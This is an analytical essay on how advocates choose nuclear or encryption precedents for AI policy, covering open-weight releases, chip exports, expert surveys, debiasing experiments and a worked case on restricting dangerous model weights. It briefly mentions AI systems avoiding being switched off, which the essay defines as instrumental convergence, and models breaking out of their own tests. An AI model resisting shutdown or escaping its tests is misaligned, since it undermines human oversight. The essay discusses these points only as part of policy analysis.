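It fits August 2026 less well, because Meta was then promising to publish Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model, which was more capable than the system it had kept closed in April. The promise also came after a summer of security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta itself. Glimmer alone would fit, since a careful developer could publish a small model while holding back a large one, and The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) describes Glimmer as much smaller than the leading models.

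Zuckerberg could reply that the marginal risk had fallen since April, because strong Chinese models were already public by August. Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model against its attacker was also new evidence in favour of openness. And he still addressed safety, saying that Meta's independent directors would get the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

The commercial explanation has fewer problems. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the earlier turn away from open models to the poor reception of Llama 4, not to safety. By August 2026 demand for open models was growing because companies worried about their AI bills. But this is a journalist's account of Meta's reasons, and nobody has published internal documents confirming it.

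The essay also shows how a description can favour one side. Zuckerberg presents the alternative to wide distribution as a concentration of power. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, replied by asking governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development (Fortune, 2026). A pause would stop the leading companies too, so it wouldn't obviously concentrate power, although somebody would need enough power to enforce it.

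On chips, Zuckerberg sounds more like a safety advocate. According to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*, he wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips to slow China down, and he warns that falling behind could become a bigger security problem than the individual risks of AI. He would therefore control chips, the scarce input, and let finished models circulate freely. This position suits a company that buys chips and competes with Chinese developers of open models. It is also consistent for anyone who thinks governments can stop a shipment of chips but not the copying of a file.

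### OpenAI's inspectorate and its open models

OpenAI's founders asked for an international inspectorate in May 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, and within days Altman said publicly that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. On the surface, the company appears to have demanded controls while it was ahead and favoured openness once it had competition.

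The release may still be consistent with the founders' proposal, which exempted open-source projects below a high threshold. OpenAI also delayed the models for further safety tests. Its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that even this version didn't reach the level the company calls "High". OpenAI was judging its own product, but a company that wanted only publicity would have had little reason to run such a demanding test.

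The proposal stated no threshold, so almost any release could be consistent with it. Altman's Senate testimony makes a better comparison. In May 2023 he recommended an agency that would license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told another committee that requiring government approval before companies could release powerful AI would be disastrous. Models had become much more capable in those two years, which on his earlier reasoning should have strengthened the case for licensing. The audience had also changed, since a new administration opposed to heavy regulation had taken office in January 2025.

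He may have had honest reasons for changing his mind. DeepSeek had shown that China was closer behind than many Americans thought, so a slow approval process would have seemed a greater disadvantage. He might also have seen enough of Europe's AI law to lose faith in regulators. Either reason would be a response to facts about rivals and governments, not about how dangerous the models were. The change therefore supports the view that competition had come to matter more in his comparison, though it can't show whether he was aware of this.

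OpenAI has occasionally admitted to both kinds of reason. When it withheld technical details of GPT-4 in March 2023, its report cited the competitive landscape and the safety implications.

### Selling chips to China

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects comparisons between AI chips and nuclear weapons. He stresses that the chips have many ordinary uses and argues that export bans push Chinese firms to develop their own.

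Each man's comparison suits his company, and an observer who knew only what each company sells could have guessed both positions. Nvidia loses sales when the government restricts chip exports. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would be weaker with fewer chips.

The dates are some evidence that Amodei's position is sincere. He was already asking the Senate to secure the supply chain for AI chips in July 2023, when no Chinese model was a serious commercial threat to Anthropic. In September 2025 Anthropic also gave up some revenue by ending service to companies with majority Chinese ownership, although this may have earned it goodwill in Washington.

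Huang's position is harder to test, because his beliefs and his interests have both favoured selling chips for as long as the export controls have existed. This overlap is not evidence that he is insincere, and Horowitz and Kahn, who sell no chips, also reject the nuclear comparison. If Huang also opposed a restriction that harmed Nvidia's competitors but not Nvidia, his argument that controls are futile would look more like a general belief.

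The comparison also makes two separate claims, that a chip is like a weapon and that a rival with enough chips could gain a dangerous military advantage. A chip can't hurt anyone until somebody trains or runs a model on it, so in that respect it is more like a centrifuge than a bomb. Someone could accept the claim about military advantage and still find North Korea a misleading choice of customer, because China already has nuclear weapons and makes many of the world's electronics.

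### Nuclear weapons or nuclear energy

A July 2026 column in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, argues that the United States treats leading AI models like nuclear weapons, which it must guard, while China treats them like nuclear energy, which it can share and sell to win friends. The columnist observes that both Cold War superpowers used civilian nuclear technology in this way, even while they raced to build bombs.

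The columnist then asks whether China's position is sincere. While Chinese models were behind, China had an obvious incentive to give them away, since free models cut into American companies' profits. But Beijing let Moonshot publish Kimi K3 even though it came close to the leading American models. The columnist thinks this should make people "a little more confident" that the Chinese really do regard AI as a normal technology.

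K3 is the right kind of test but a weak one, because it had not overtaken the American models and the incentive to undercut their developers remained. The test would be stronger if a Chinese company took a clear lead. If Beijing then kept publication free, belief would be the better explanation. If it ended publication, the earlier openness would look like a tactic, unless the new model was dangerous in ways that the older ones weren't.

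The column also offers a more cynical reading, in which China is betting that open models will work in its favor whether or not AI proves safe. If AI turns out to be fairly safe, open models weaken the American lead. If someone causes an "AI Chernobyl" with a Chinese model, the backlash may still hurt American companies most, because the American public already distrusts AI. No event could count against this reading.

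Neither country acts on a single shared belief. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. A government that regarded advanced models as nuclear weapons would be very unlikely to exempt the ones that anyone can download.

The history of nuclear energy is also less reassuring than the contrast suggests. Countries that exported reactors usually asked for promises of peaceful use, and later for inspections. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Someone who wants AI treated like nuclear energy could therefore be asking for a lot of control.

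#### The reactor as a warning against regulation

Other people cite nuclear power to argue for less regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, argued in 2023 that excessive precaution had held back civilian nuclear power, and called this one of the worst mistakes Western societies had made in his lifetime. On this view, fear of accidents led countries to burn more coal, and pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than reactors do. Regulators who slow AI down would likewise prevent visible accidents while blocking benefits that nobody sees.

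Advocates use the nuclear industry both as a model for AI inspections and as a warning against them. People who want inspections compare how AI and nuclear technology can cause harm. Andreessen compares what society loses if it doesn't use them. Both comparisons are relevant to a decision about AI, and a person could reasonably want both to prevent the spread of nuclear bombs and to build more reactors.

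Whether the warning is a good one depends on why American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. Safety rules made plants slower and more expensive to build. But utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because interest rates were high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. If finance and demand were the main causes, the case is weaker evidence against regulation than Andreessen needs.

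His investments would benefit from light regulation. But some environmentalists with no stake in the nuclear industry switched to supporting nuclear power because of climate change, and they make much the same complaint about reactor rules. People with no stake in AI companies can make the argument too, so readers can't infer a person's motive from the argument alone.

### Who told the Senate about AI

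Companies also have chances to supply the comparisons that politicians use. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people gave 15 hours of testimony.

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point gives the figure as ten of sixteen. Her list of all 21 witnesses is more mixed. She places eight in the technology industry alone, including Altman, Amodei and executives from Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia. Three more, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have ties to both industry and research, and two used to work in industry. Industry's share is 38 percent if only the first eight are counted and 62 percent if all thirteen are. The others were academics, representatives of media companies and a state election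 official.

She groups the statements into themes and finds three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it according to American values. The passages she quotes describe past technologies in very little detail. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", because anyone can get the algorithms and send the software anywhere. Senator Richard Blumenthal compared the rush to build AI with the Gold Rush, and concluded that a pause wasn't going to happen.

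Dally's remark is an example of selection. He stressed how easily software travels, while his company, Nvidia, designs the chips that safety advocates regard as the chokepoint. The remark was true, and a computer scientist who had spent decades watching software spread might well have made it without thinking of Nvidia's sales.

Leach argues that senators took up such ideas from industry, but the order of events doesn't always support this. Senator Cory Booker used the genie image at the first hearing, in May 2023, before Dally used it at the third, in September. The metaphor is also a cliché that either man could have picked up anywhere. Leach's example of curing cancer supports her argument better. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but couldn't yet, and at the second Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that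 reservation.

Senator Josh Hawley opened the first hearing by asking whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and Blumenthal said Congress had failed to act in time on social media. In September 2023 the two senators proposed licences for the most capable models. That proposal seems to conflict with Leach's claim that the belief in inevitability kept Blumenthal from considering regulation that would limit AI companies.

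Leach has a point of view too. She regards AI systems as machines that copy and predict without understanding, and she faults the hearings for neglecting present harms such as energy use and discrimination. She chose representative quotations but didn't count how often each idea came up. Her study is good evidence that industry had many opportunities to shape the discussion, but weaker evidence of how much industry actually shaped it.

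### Different beliefs about the danger

Surveys offer some evidence on whether the camps sincerely disagree about what AI will do.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on or study AI, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. He found that their opinions clustered into two outlooks. People with the first see AI as a controllable tool, comparable to other software, and tend to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. People with the second expect advanced AI to act as an agent that is hard to control, and see it as more like a species than a tool.

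The participants rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
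| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, which is not what one would expect if money explained most of the disagreement. Industry staff were less inclined than academics to say that safety work wastes time (1.86 against 2.29). Safety researchers gave different answers. They also have interests, because their grants and jobs depend on other people taking the danger seriously, but the views they expressed could equally be the reason they went into the field.

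These numbers are weak evidence. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to do so. Safety researchers made up 9 percent of the sample, or about ten people, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported Field's own work. Their nine average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of them completed this part of the survey.

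Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research. Only 21 percent knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the idea were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When participants read one of four short articles, three of them warnings about technology, their opinions barely changed.

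#### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, gave people far longer to persuade each other. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group were specialists, while nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record at predicting world events.

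Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Even these small changes had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

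The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would judge that AI systems had gained certain dangerous abilities to act on their own. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

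Much of the remaining disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on most continents. Each group relied on its own precedent, and the choice of precedent came before most of the detailed argument.

Superforecasters have no obvious commercial stake in whether AI is dangerous, so this is evidence that people can disagree by a factor of more than a hundred for reasons other than profit. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a similar outcome from an earlier, larger tournament. Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, didn't materially move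 either side.

However, the smaller study has its own selection problem. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, also paid for much work on the dangers of AI, and Open Philanthropy staff helped recruit the concerned participants. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far apart experts are in general. The institute's researchers also acknowledge that people can resist arguments for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as loyalty to colleagues.

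The disagreement about probability may matter less for policy than it seems. Several sceptics thought that even a 1 percent risk would be far too high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a small chance of such a disaster and a 25 percent chance. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were also much closer, with the sceptics putting the probability of severe harm from AI, including large falls in population or well-being, at 30 percent and the concerned participants at 40 percent. Neither the institute nor Field asked whether companies should publish weights, so the surveys show different beliefs about danger but not that these beliefs lead people to favour one precedent over the other.

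### When people choose the employer that fits

People who think AI is dangerous apply for jobs at safety organisations, and people who love open software apply to companies that publish their models. An employee's opinions will then match the employer's interests even if the employer never influenced them.

Suppose 30 percent of all AI researchers are worried about catastrophe, and a survey finds that 90 of the 100 employees at a safety institute are worried. All 90 may have been worried when they applied. Or the institute may have hired at random, so that only 30 were worried at first and another 60 later adopted their colleagues' view. A single survey gives the same result in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to survey the same people before they took the job and again a few years later, which neither Field nor the Forecasting Research Institute did.

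Belief and interest are also hard to tell apart at companies. Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with colleagues who shared his concern about safety. Their beliefs helped create the business, whose interests now match those beliefs. But it now has investors and customers and is often compared with its rivals, and any of these could keep a belief in place after the evidence for it had weakened. Zuckerberg had been running Meta for almost two decades before he had to decide whether to publish a large language model, so it is more natural to suspect interest in his case, though he could have held his views about open software for just as long.

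People who leave a company help show whether their views came from belief or from their employer's interests. Hinton left Google in May 2023 and said he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He had been much less worried a few years earlier, and he attributed the change to how capable the new models had become. Yann LeCun, who signed Mozilla's statement while he worked for Meta, kept defending open models after Meta had turned towards closed ones and he had left to start his own company. Hinton was 75 and could afford to retire, and LeCun had a new business to promote, so neither sacrificed as much as he might have. A junior researcher who gave up a salary and shares over the same question would be better evidence, but junior researchers seldom leave a public record of what they believed before they were hired.

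## Tests of remedies: fixing the dimensions before naming the precedent

Outsiders may never learn why Zuckerberg or Amodei chose the comparisons they did. A remedy that left people less room to adjust a comparison would still be useful, because nobody would have to prove a motive before applying it. Psychologists have tested several such remedies, mostly on people choosing between applicants or judging scientific studies.

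### Criteria that move to fit the candidate

Job applicants, like precedents, have different strengths, so the choice between them depends on which strengths count. Bias Interrupters' *Identifying Bias in Hiring Guide* (2022) describes a pattern called casuistry. People tended to choose a man over the women he was competing with both when he had more experience but less education and when the reverse was true, each time citing the qualification he had more of. Either reason would have sounded acceptable alone, so only someone who saw both decisions could tell that the standard had changed.

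*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six experiments on this pattern in hiring and college admissions. Participants inflated the relative value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had, much as an advocate can double the weight of catastrophic harm. The candidates differed in gender or race, and participants sometimes favoured groups other than their own, so loyalty to one's own group can't be the whole explanation. Norton and colleagues argue that shifting the standard lets people look unbiased to themselves as well as to others.

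Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested a remedy in 2005. Their participants judged an applicant for the job of police chief, who was either a man or a woman and either streetwise or well educated. They rated the skills of men and women with the same description similarly, but their view of what the job required depended on the applicant's gender. They rated education as more important when the applicant was a well-educated man, but not when the applicant was a well-educated woman. For a post in women's studies, participants favoured women instead. In the last experiment, some participants rated the importance of each criterion before they learned the applicant's gender, and this group showed no discrimination.

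The original finding has not held up well. Uhlmann and other colleagues later repeated parts of this work on a larger scale and found that men favoured female applicants for police chief, especially if the researchers had first made the men feel objective. Women showed some favouritism towards male applicants, but that result depended on the method of analysis. Participants who thought themselves highly objective still tended to adjust the criteria, but now to the benefit of female applicants. People who had taken part in similar studies also tended to favour women, so some may have guessed the purpose and tried not to look sexist.

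The replication used materials from the first of the 2005 experiments, not the one on commitment, so it didn't test the remedy. It suggests that people can shift criteria in either direction, as one would expect if both camps in the AI dispute do so. But it is hard to know how well a remedy works when the bias it is meant to correct changes direction between studies.

### Committing before seeing the results

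Ebersole (2019), in *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, tested commitment on a question closer to a policy dispute, whether young children do better at home or in day care. Participants read about studies that used two methods. In one, researchers assigned children to home or day care at random. In the other, they compared similar children whose parents had made different choices. Some participants had to say which method they thought was more valid before seeing any results.

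Participants who hadn't committed themselves rejected the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs. Among those who had committed themselves, Ebersole found no relation between initial beliefs and evaluations. They also changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence. Parents using home or day care reasoned much like people who only expected to have children, so a real stake in the answer apparently made little difference.

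In other experiments, Ebersole asked people to predict how well they would do on a set of difficult anagrams. The predictions of those who had to predict beforehand were further from their scores than the predictions of those who reported them afterwards, and the first group also revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. A written prediction is harder to adjust after the event, so an advocate who writes down in March how far open models will lag behind closed ones in December can't easily claim later to have expected whatever happened.

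A later analysis of the child-care data tried to separate beliefs from wishes by looking at people who believed home care was better but used day care or planned to, and so would have been glad to be wrong. An earlier, much smaller study had found that such people preferred whichever method made day care look harmless. In the larger data set, they preferred the method that supported their belief, although it was bad news for them. Because there was no wishful thinking for commitment to correct, the experiment shows that commitment can stop people's beliefs from determining what they count as good evidence, but not that it restrains people who want a particular answer.

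People's wishes may affect their judgments more in politics. *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, addresses the dispute over whether partisans judge new information impartially. It applies the scientific practice of blinding, in which people judge something without information that could bias them, and reports that this both revealed and reduced partisan bias.

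Removing the influence of beliefs isn't always an improvement, either. Someone with good evidence that home care is better has some reason to suspect a single study that finds the opposite. The same goes for a virologist who doubts a report that a chatbot taught novices to grow a virus. Under commitment, the virologist says in advance what a convincing trial would look like but doesn't have to give up the doubt.

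### Asking for fairness and asking about the other side

A 1979 experiment showed that people who disagreed about the death penalty judged the quality of studies on deterrence largely by their results. Lord, Lepper and Preston repeated it in *Considering the opposite* (1984) with two kinds of instruction, quoted here from Mind Hacks' *How to overcome bias* (2017). The researchers told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror. They told others to ask at each step whether they would have made the same evaluation if the same study had "produced results on the other side of the issue".

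The question about the other side corrected more of the bias than the appeal to fairness did. A parallel experiment, on how people test their first impressions of someone's personality, gave the same result. Lord and colleagues ran the two experiments with only 150 participants in total. They also found that materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable helped, even without any instruction to think about it. A briefing on AI could do the same by printing "nobody can recall a published model" next to "others may soon publish an equivalent".

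An appeal to fairness probably does little because most people already think they are being fair. A question about the other side gives them something specific to check. A much larger contest between remedies, with over 20,000 participants, had a similar result. Researchers tested 30 interventions meant to stop people from favouring attractive candidates in an imaginary admissions task, and identified four that reduced discrimination. The most effective mostly gave people a concrete strategy for focusing on the relevant criteria and ignoring the rest.

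Dan Simon, who ran the Quest experiments with Holyoak, later reported that coherence shifts became smaller, but didn't disappear, when people had to consider seriously that the other side might have the better case.

Zenker (2018) lists techniques for reducing bias in legal decisions, including review by higher courts and reminders of the opposite standpoint. By Zenker's definition, a technique succeeds if it changes the decision a mental shortcut would have produced and the new decision meets a standard such as the law. There is no agreed standard for choosing a precedent for AI, so a test of these remedies could show that people had become more consistent, but not that they had picked the right precedent.

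### Likenesses, differences and the swap test

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught public officials at Harvard how to use history, gave the best-known practical advice on analogies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before relying on an analogy, they wrote, officials should list how it resembles the present case and how it differs. They should also separate what they know about the present case from what is unclear and what they presume.

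One of their examples is the American swine flu programme of 1976. After a soldier died of a new strain of flu, officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, the pandemic never came, and some of them developed a paralysing illness. Russell Alexander, one of the government's scientific advisers, had asked what new evidence would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it. Neustadt and May recommend asking a similar question about every such decision.

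An essay published by the Rockefeller Foundation applies their advice to AI. A call for "an FDA for AI" suggests that a government agency should inspect and approve products, while "an MPAA for AI", named after the American film studios' association, suggests that the industry should regulate itself. The essay argues that both phrases obscure that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a single industry.

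The essay describes Korea as the precedent that warned Johnson's advisers against a quagmire in Vietnam, but in Khong's account Korea mainly encouraged them to send troops. Two people could list the same similarities to Korea and still draw opposite lessons, so each should also write down what they think happened there and why.

Lists of likenesses and differences have another weakness, which is that someone has already named the precedent. Ball and Bundy both listed differences accurately, and each examined the precedent he wanted to discredit. A procedure that takes the experiments seriously would settle the dimensions first:

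1. State one policy question, including whom the policy would bind.
2. List the dimensions that could make such a policy succeed or fail, without naming a precedent.
3. Let each camp add dimensions that the other has left out.
4. Describe each dimension in words that both camps accept, and agree how much it counts.
5. Apply the swap test to each dimension.
6. Name the precedents and compare them with AI on every dimension, side by side.
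7. Say what evidence would change the answer.

In the swap test, an advocate imagines that the facts on one dimension are reversed so that it favours the rival precedent, then says whether that dimension should still count as much. The test adapts a question that Lord and colleagues put to people reading about the death penalty.

An honest advocate may sometimes answer no when asked whether different facts would reverse their conclusion. For example, if a model is harmless, that is enough reason to let people publish it, but banning a dangerous model could still be a mistake because the ban might not work. The advocate should explain this before anyone looks at the facts, because an explanation given afterwards is hard to tell from an excuse. A dishonest advocate can answer yes, but if the answer is in writing, critics can quote it if the facts do change.

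### A worked case: publishing a dangerous model

Suppose a committee asks whether the United States should ban developers from publishing the weights of any model that, in independent tests, greatly improves a novice's chances of completing dangerous laboratory work. Hinton draws the nuclear comparison, arguing that weights are like fissile material because they are the expensive part. Coin Center argues from encryption that such rules restrain defenders but not attackers, as key escrow would have done.

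Stating the question this narrowly excludes small models, chip exports and people who use a model through a company's servers. A history of uranium enrichment that supports export controls on chips therefore doesn't yet answer it.

In the second step, the committee asks which facts would affect whether the rule works. It lists the harm one user could do with a copy, the cost of making an equivalent model, whether anyone can withdraw copies, how soon foreign developers will publish an equivalent, and what lawful users would lose. Safety advocates add the time defenders need to prepare, and open-weights advocates add the power the rule would give to the few companies still holding such models.

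Next, the committee replaces "irreversible" with a statement that developers can't withdraw copies after publication, and "inevitable" with a statement that others may publish an equivalent after some number of months. It doesn't list "scarce chips" separately from the cost of making an equivalent, because that would count much the same barrier twice. It fixes the baseline for harm at what a novice could do with a search engine, so that a series of releases can't make each new model look harmless by comparison with earlier ones.

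The swap test challenges both arguments. In Hinton's argument, the high cost of training is a reason to restrict publication. If an equally dangerous model cost 10,000 dollars to train, the low cost should count against restricting it, because publication would remove hardly any barrier. In Coin Center's argument, the availability of substitutes is a reason not to restrict. If no foreign developer could produce an equivalent for two years, would that count in favour of the rule? An advocate who says no must have another objection, perhaps that governments shouldn't decide what people may publish, and that objection should be listed separately.

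Only now does the committee compare the precedents:

| Dimension | The nuclear argument | The encryption argument |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one copy | Must add evidence that the model supplies what novices lack | Must concede that encryption hides crimes but doesn't supply the means of attack |
| Cost of an equivalent | Must concede that the barrier shrinks as training gets cheaper | Must concede that one programmer could write PGP, while few firms can train a leading model |
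| Withdrawing copies | Must concede that inspectors can't seize every copy of a file as they can seize plutonium | Must concede that this makes the decision before publication more important |
| Equivalents from abroad | Must add a plan for developers outside American law | Must add evidence that an equivalent will appear soon |
| Losses to lawful users | Must concede that plutonium has few private users and AI has many | Must add a reason why access through a company's servers isn't enough |
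| Time for defenders | Must add what defenders would do with the delay | Must concede that a vaccine takes longer than a software update |
| Power of the remaining holders | Must concede that the Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured five states | Must concede that key escrow gave the government access to messages, which this rule doesn't |

Both arguments hold in a narrower form. The nuclear argument is strongest before anyone else has published an equivalent model, and the encryption argument is strongest afterwards. The committee could therefore adopt the rule with an expiry date and renew it only if the evidence still supports it. Alexander's question gives the conditions for dropping the rule. The committee would have reason to do so if a trial showed that the model barely helped novices, or if a foreign developer produced an equivalent.

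The two sides could still disagree about every number. A simple formula shows which numbers matter. Let *d* be the months of delay that the rule gains before an equivalent appears, *p* the extra chance of a disaster in each month after publication, *H* the cost of the disaster, *V* the monthly loss to lawful users, and *F* the fixed cost of running the rule. Then

net gain = d(pH − V) − F

With invented figures of 0.1 percent for *p*, 10 billion dollars for *H*, 6 million for *V* and 12 million for *F*, each month of delay prevents an expected loss of 10 million dollars and costs lawful users 6 million. After subtracting *F*, four months of delay give a net gain of 4 million, and two months a net loss of 4 million. If lawful users lost 15 million a month instead, the rule would do net harm however long the delay, and a longer delay would do more. If the disaster would cost 10 trillion dollars,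 a one-day delay would be enough to justify the rule.

So the lag between open and closed models, which both camps often cite, determines the answer only in the middle range. Outside that range, the answer depends on the size and probability of the harm, on which the forecasters of 2023 disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred. The formula also leaves out two things that are hard to express in dollars: what defenders could achieve during the delay, which would favour the rule, and the danger of concentrated power, which would count against it.

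### Where the procedure can fail

Uhlmann and Cohen's participants committed to their criteria before they knew whom the criteria would help. AI advocates can't do this, because they already know that "scale of harm" favours the nuclear precedent and "ease of copying" favours encryption. They can therefore design a list of criteria to favour one precedent without naming it. The procedure should work better with people who haven't chosen a side, such as legislative staff or a citizens' panel. Organisers could also describe the precedents without naming them, though most readers would recognise nuclear technology from a mention of enriched uranium.

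Whoever draws up the first list of dimensions also has an advantage. Letting the other camp add to it helps, but a camp could add five versions of the same point. Limiting each camp to two additions and merging those that overlap would prevent the most obvious abuse, but whoever decides which ones overlap may also have a view on which precedent fits.

A fixed list can also preserve a mistake. A committee that settled its dimensions in 2023 might well have left out whether models can break out of their own tests, which became an obvious concern in the summer of 2026. People should be free to add a dimension later if they say what they learned and apply the swap test again.

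Hiring also differs from AI policy. Participants in those experiments made one decision with no lasting consequences and never had to defend it to an employer or a donor. They all knew they were filling a job, whereas AI advocates often disagree about which question to ask. Safety advocates may want to discuss how to prevent catastrophe, and open-weights advocates how to keep power dispersed, so the first step, agreeing on the dimensions, could be the hardest.

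No published experiment seems to have tested any of these remedies on precedents for AI. A researcher could randomly assign policy staff to choose their dimensions of comparison before or after reading about nuclear control and encryption, then tell half of each group that a key fact had turned out the other way. If early commitment works, those who chose first should change their conclusion when the fact changes and keep the weights they gave each dimension, while those who chose afterwards should be more likely to change the weights and keep their conclusion.

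### Barnett's case for fewer analogies

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wants people to rely much less on analogies and argue directly from evidence and detailed models of how AI systems work. He complains that analogies establish very little about real AI systems while giving the impression of a credible model. He also thinks people object to them selectively. He admits his memory may be unreliable, but he recalls getting more objections when he compares future AI to domesticated animals than he thinks he would get for comparing it to aliens, even though people have experience of animals and none of aliens.

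Barnett doesn't want to ban analogies, and critics in the online discussion of his argument thought he couldn't avoid them himself. He had written that AIs would be "born directly into our society", and one critic replied that this made readers think of children and so of something safe. Barnett answered that he meant the passage as a picture, not an argument. The critic also argued that suggestive wording can bring in the same assumptions as an open analogy without revealing them. Another participant proposed using analogies to find questions worth investigating, but never as proof.

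His examples are mostly about what AI will be like, but the argument also applies to precedents for governing it. In the worked case, the committee would do better to check three facts directly than to argue about them by comparison with plutonium or PGP. A laboratory trial can measure how much a model helps novices, developers' accounts would show what training costs, and anyone can record how many months pass before an equivalent model appears.

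There is no direct evidence for the rest of the list. Nobody has yet seen how foreign developers would respond to such a rule over ten years, or whether the officials who enforce it would expand their powers, and a detailed model of how AI systems work wouldn't help predict either. Nobody can run a trial of a treaty, so evidence on whether rival governments would keep one has to come from how well governments have kept past treaties.
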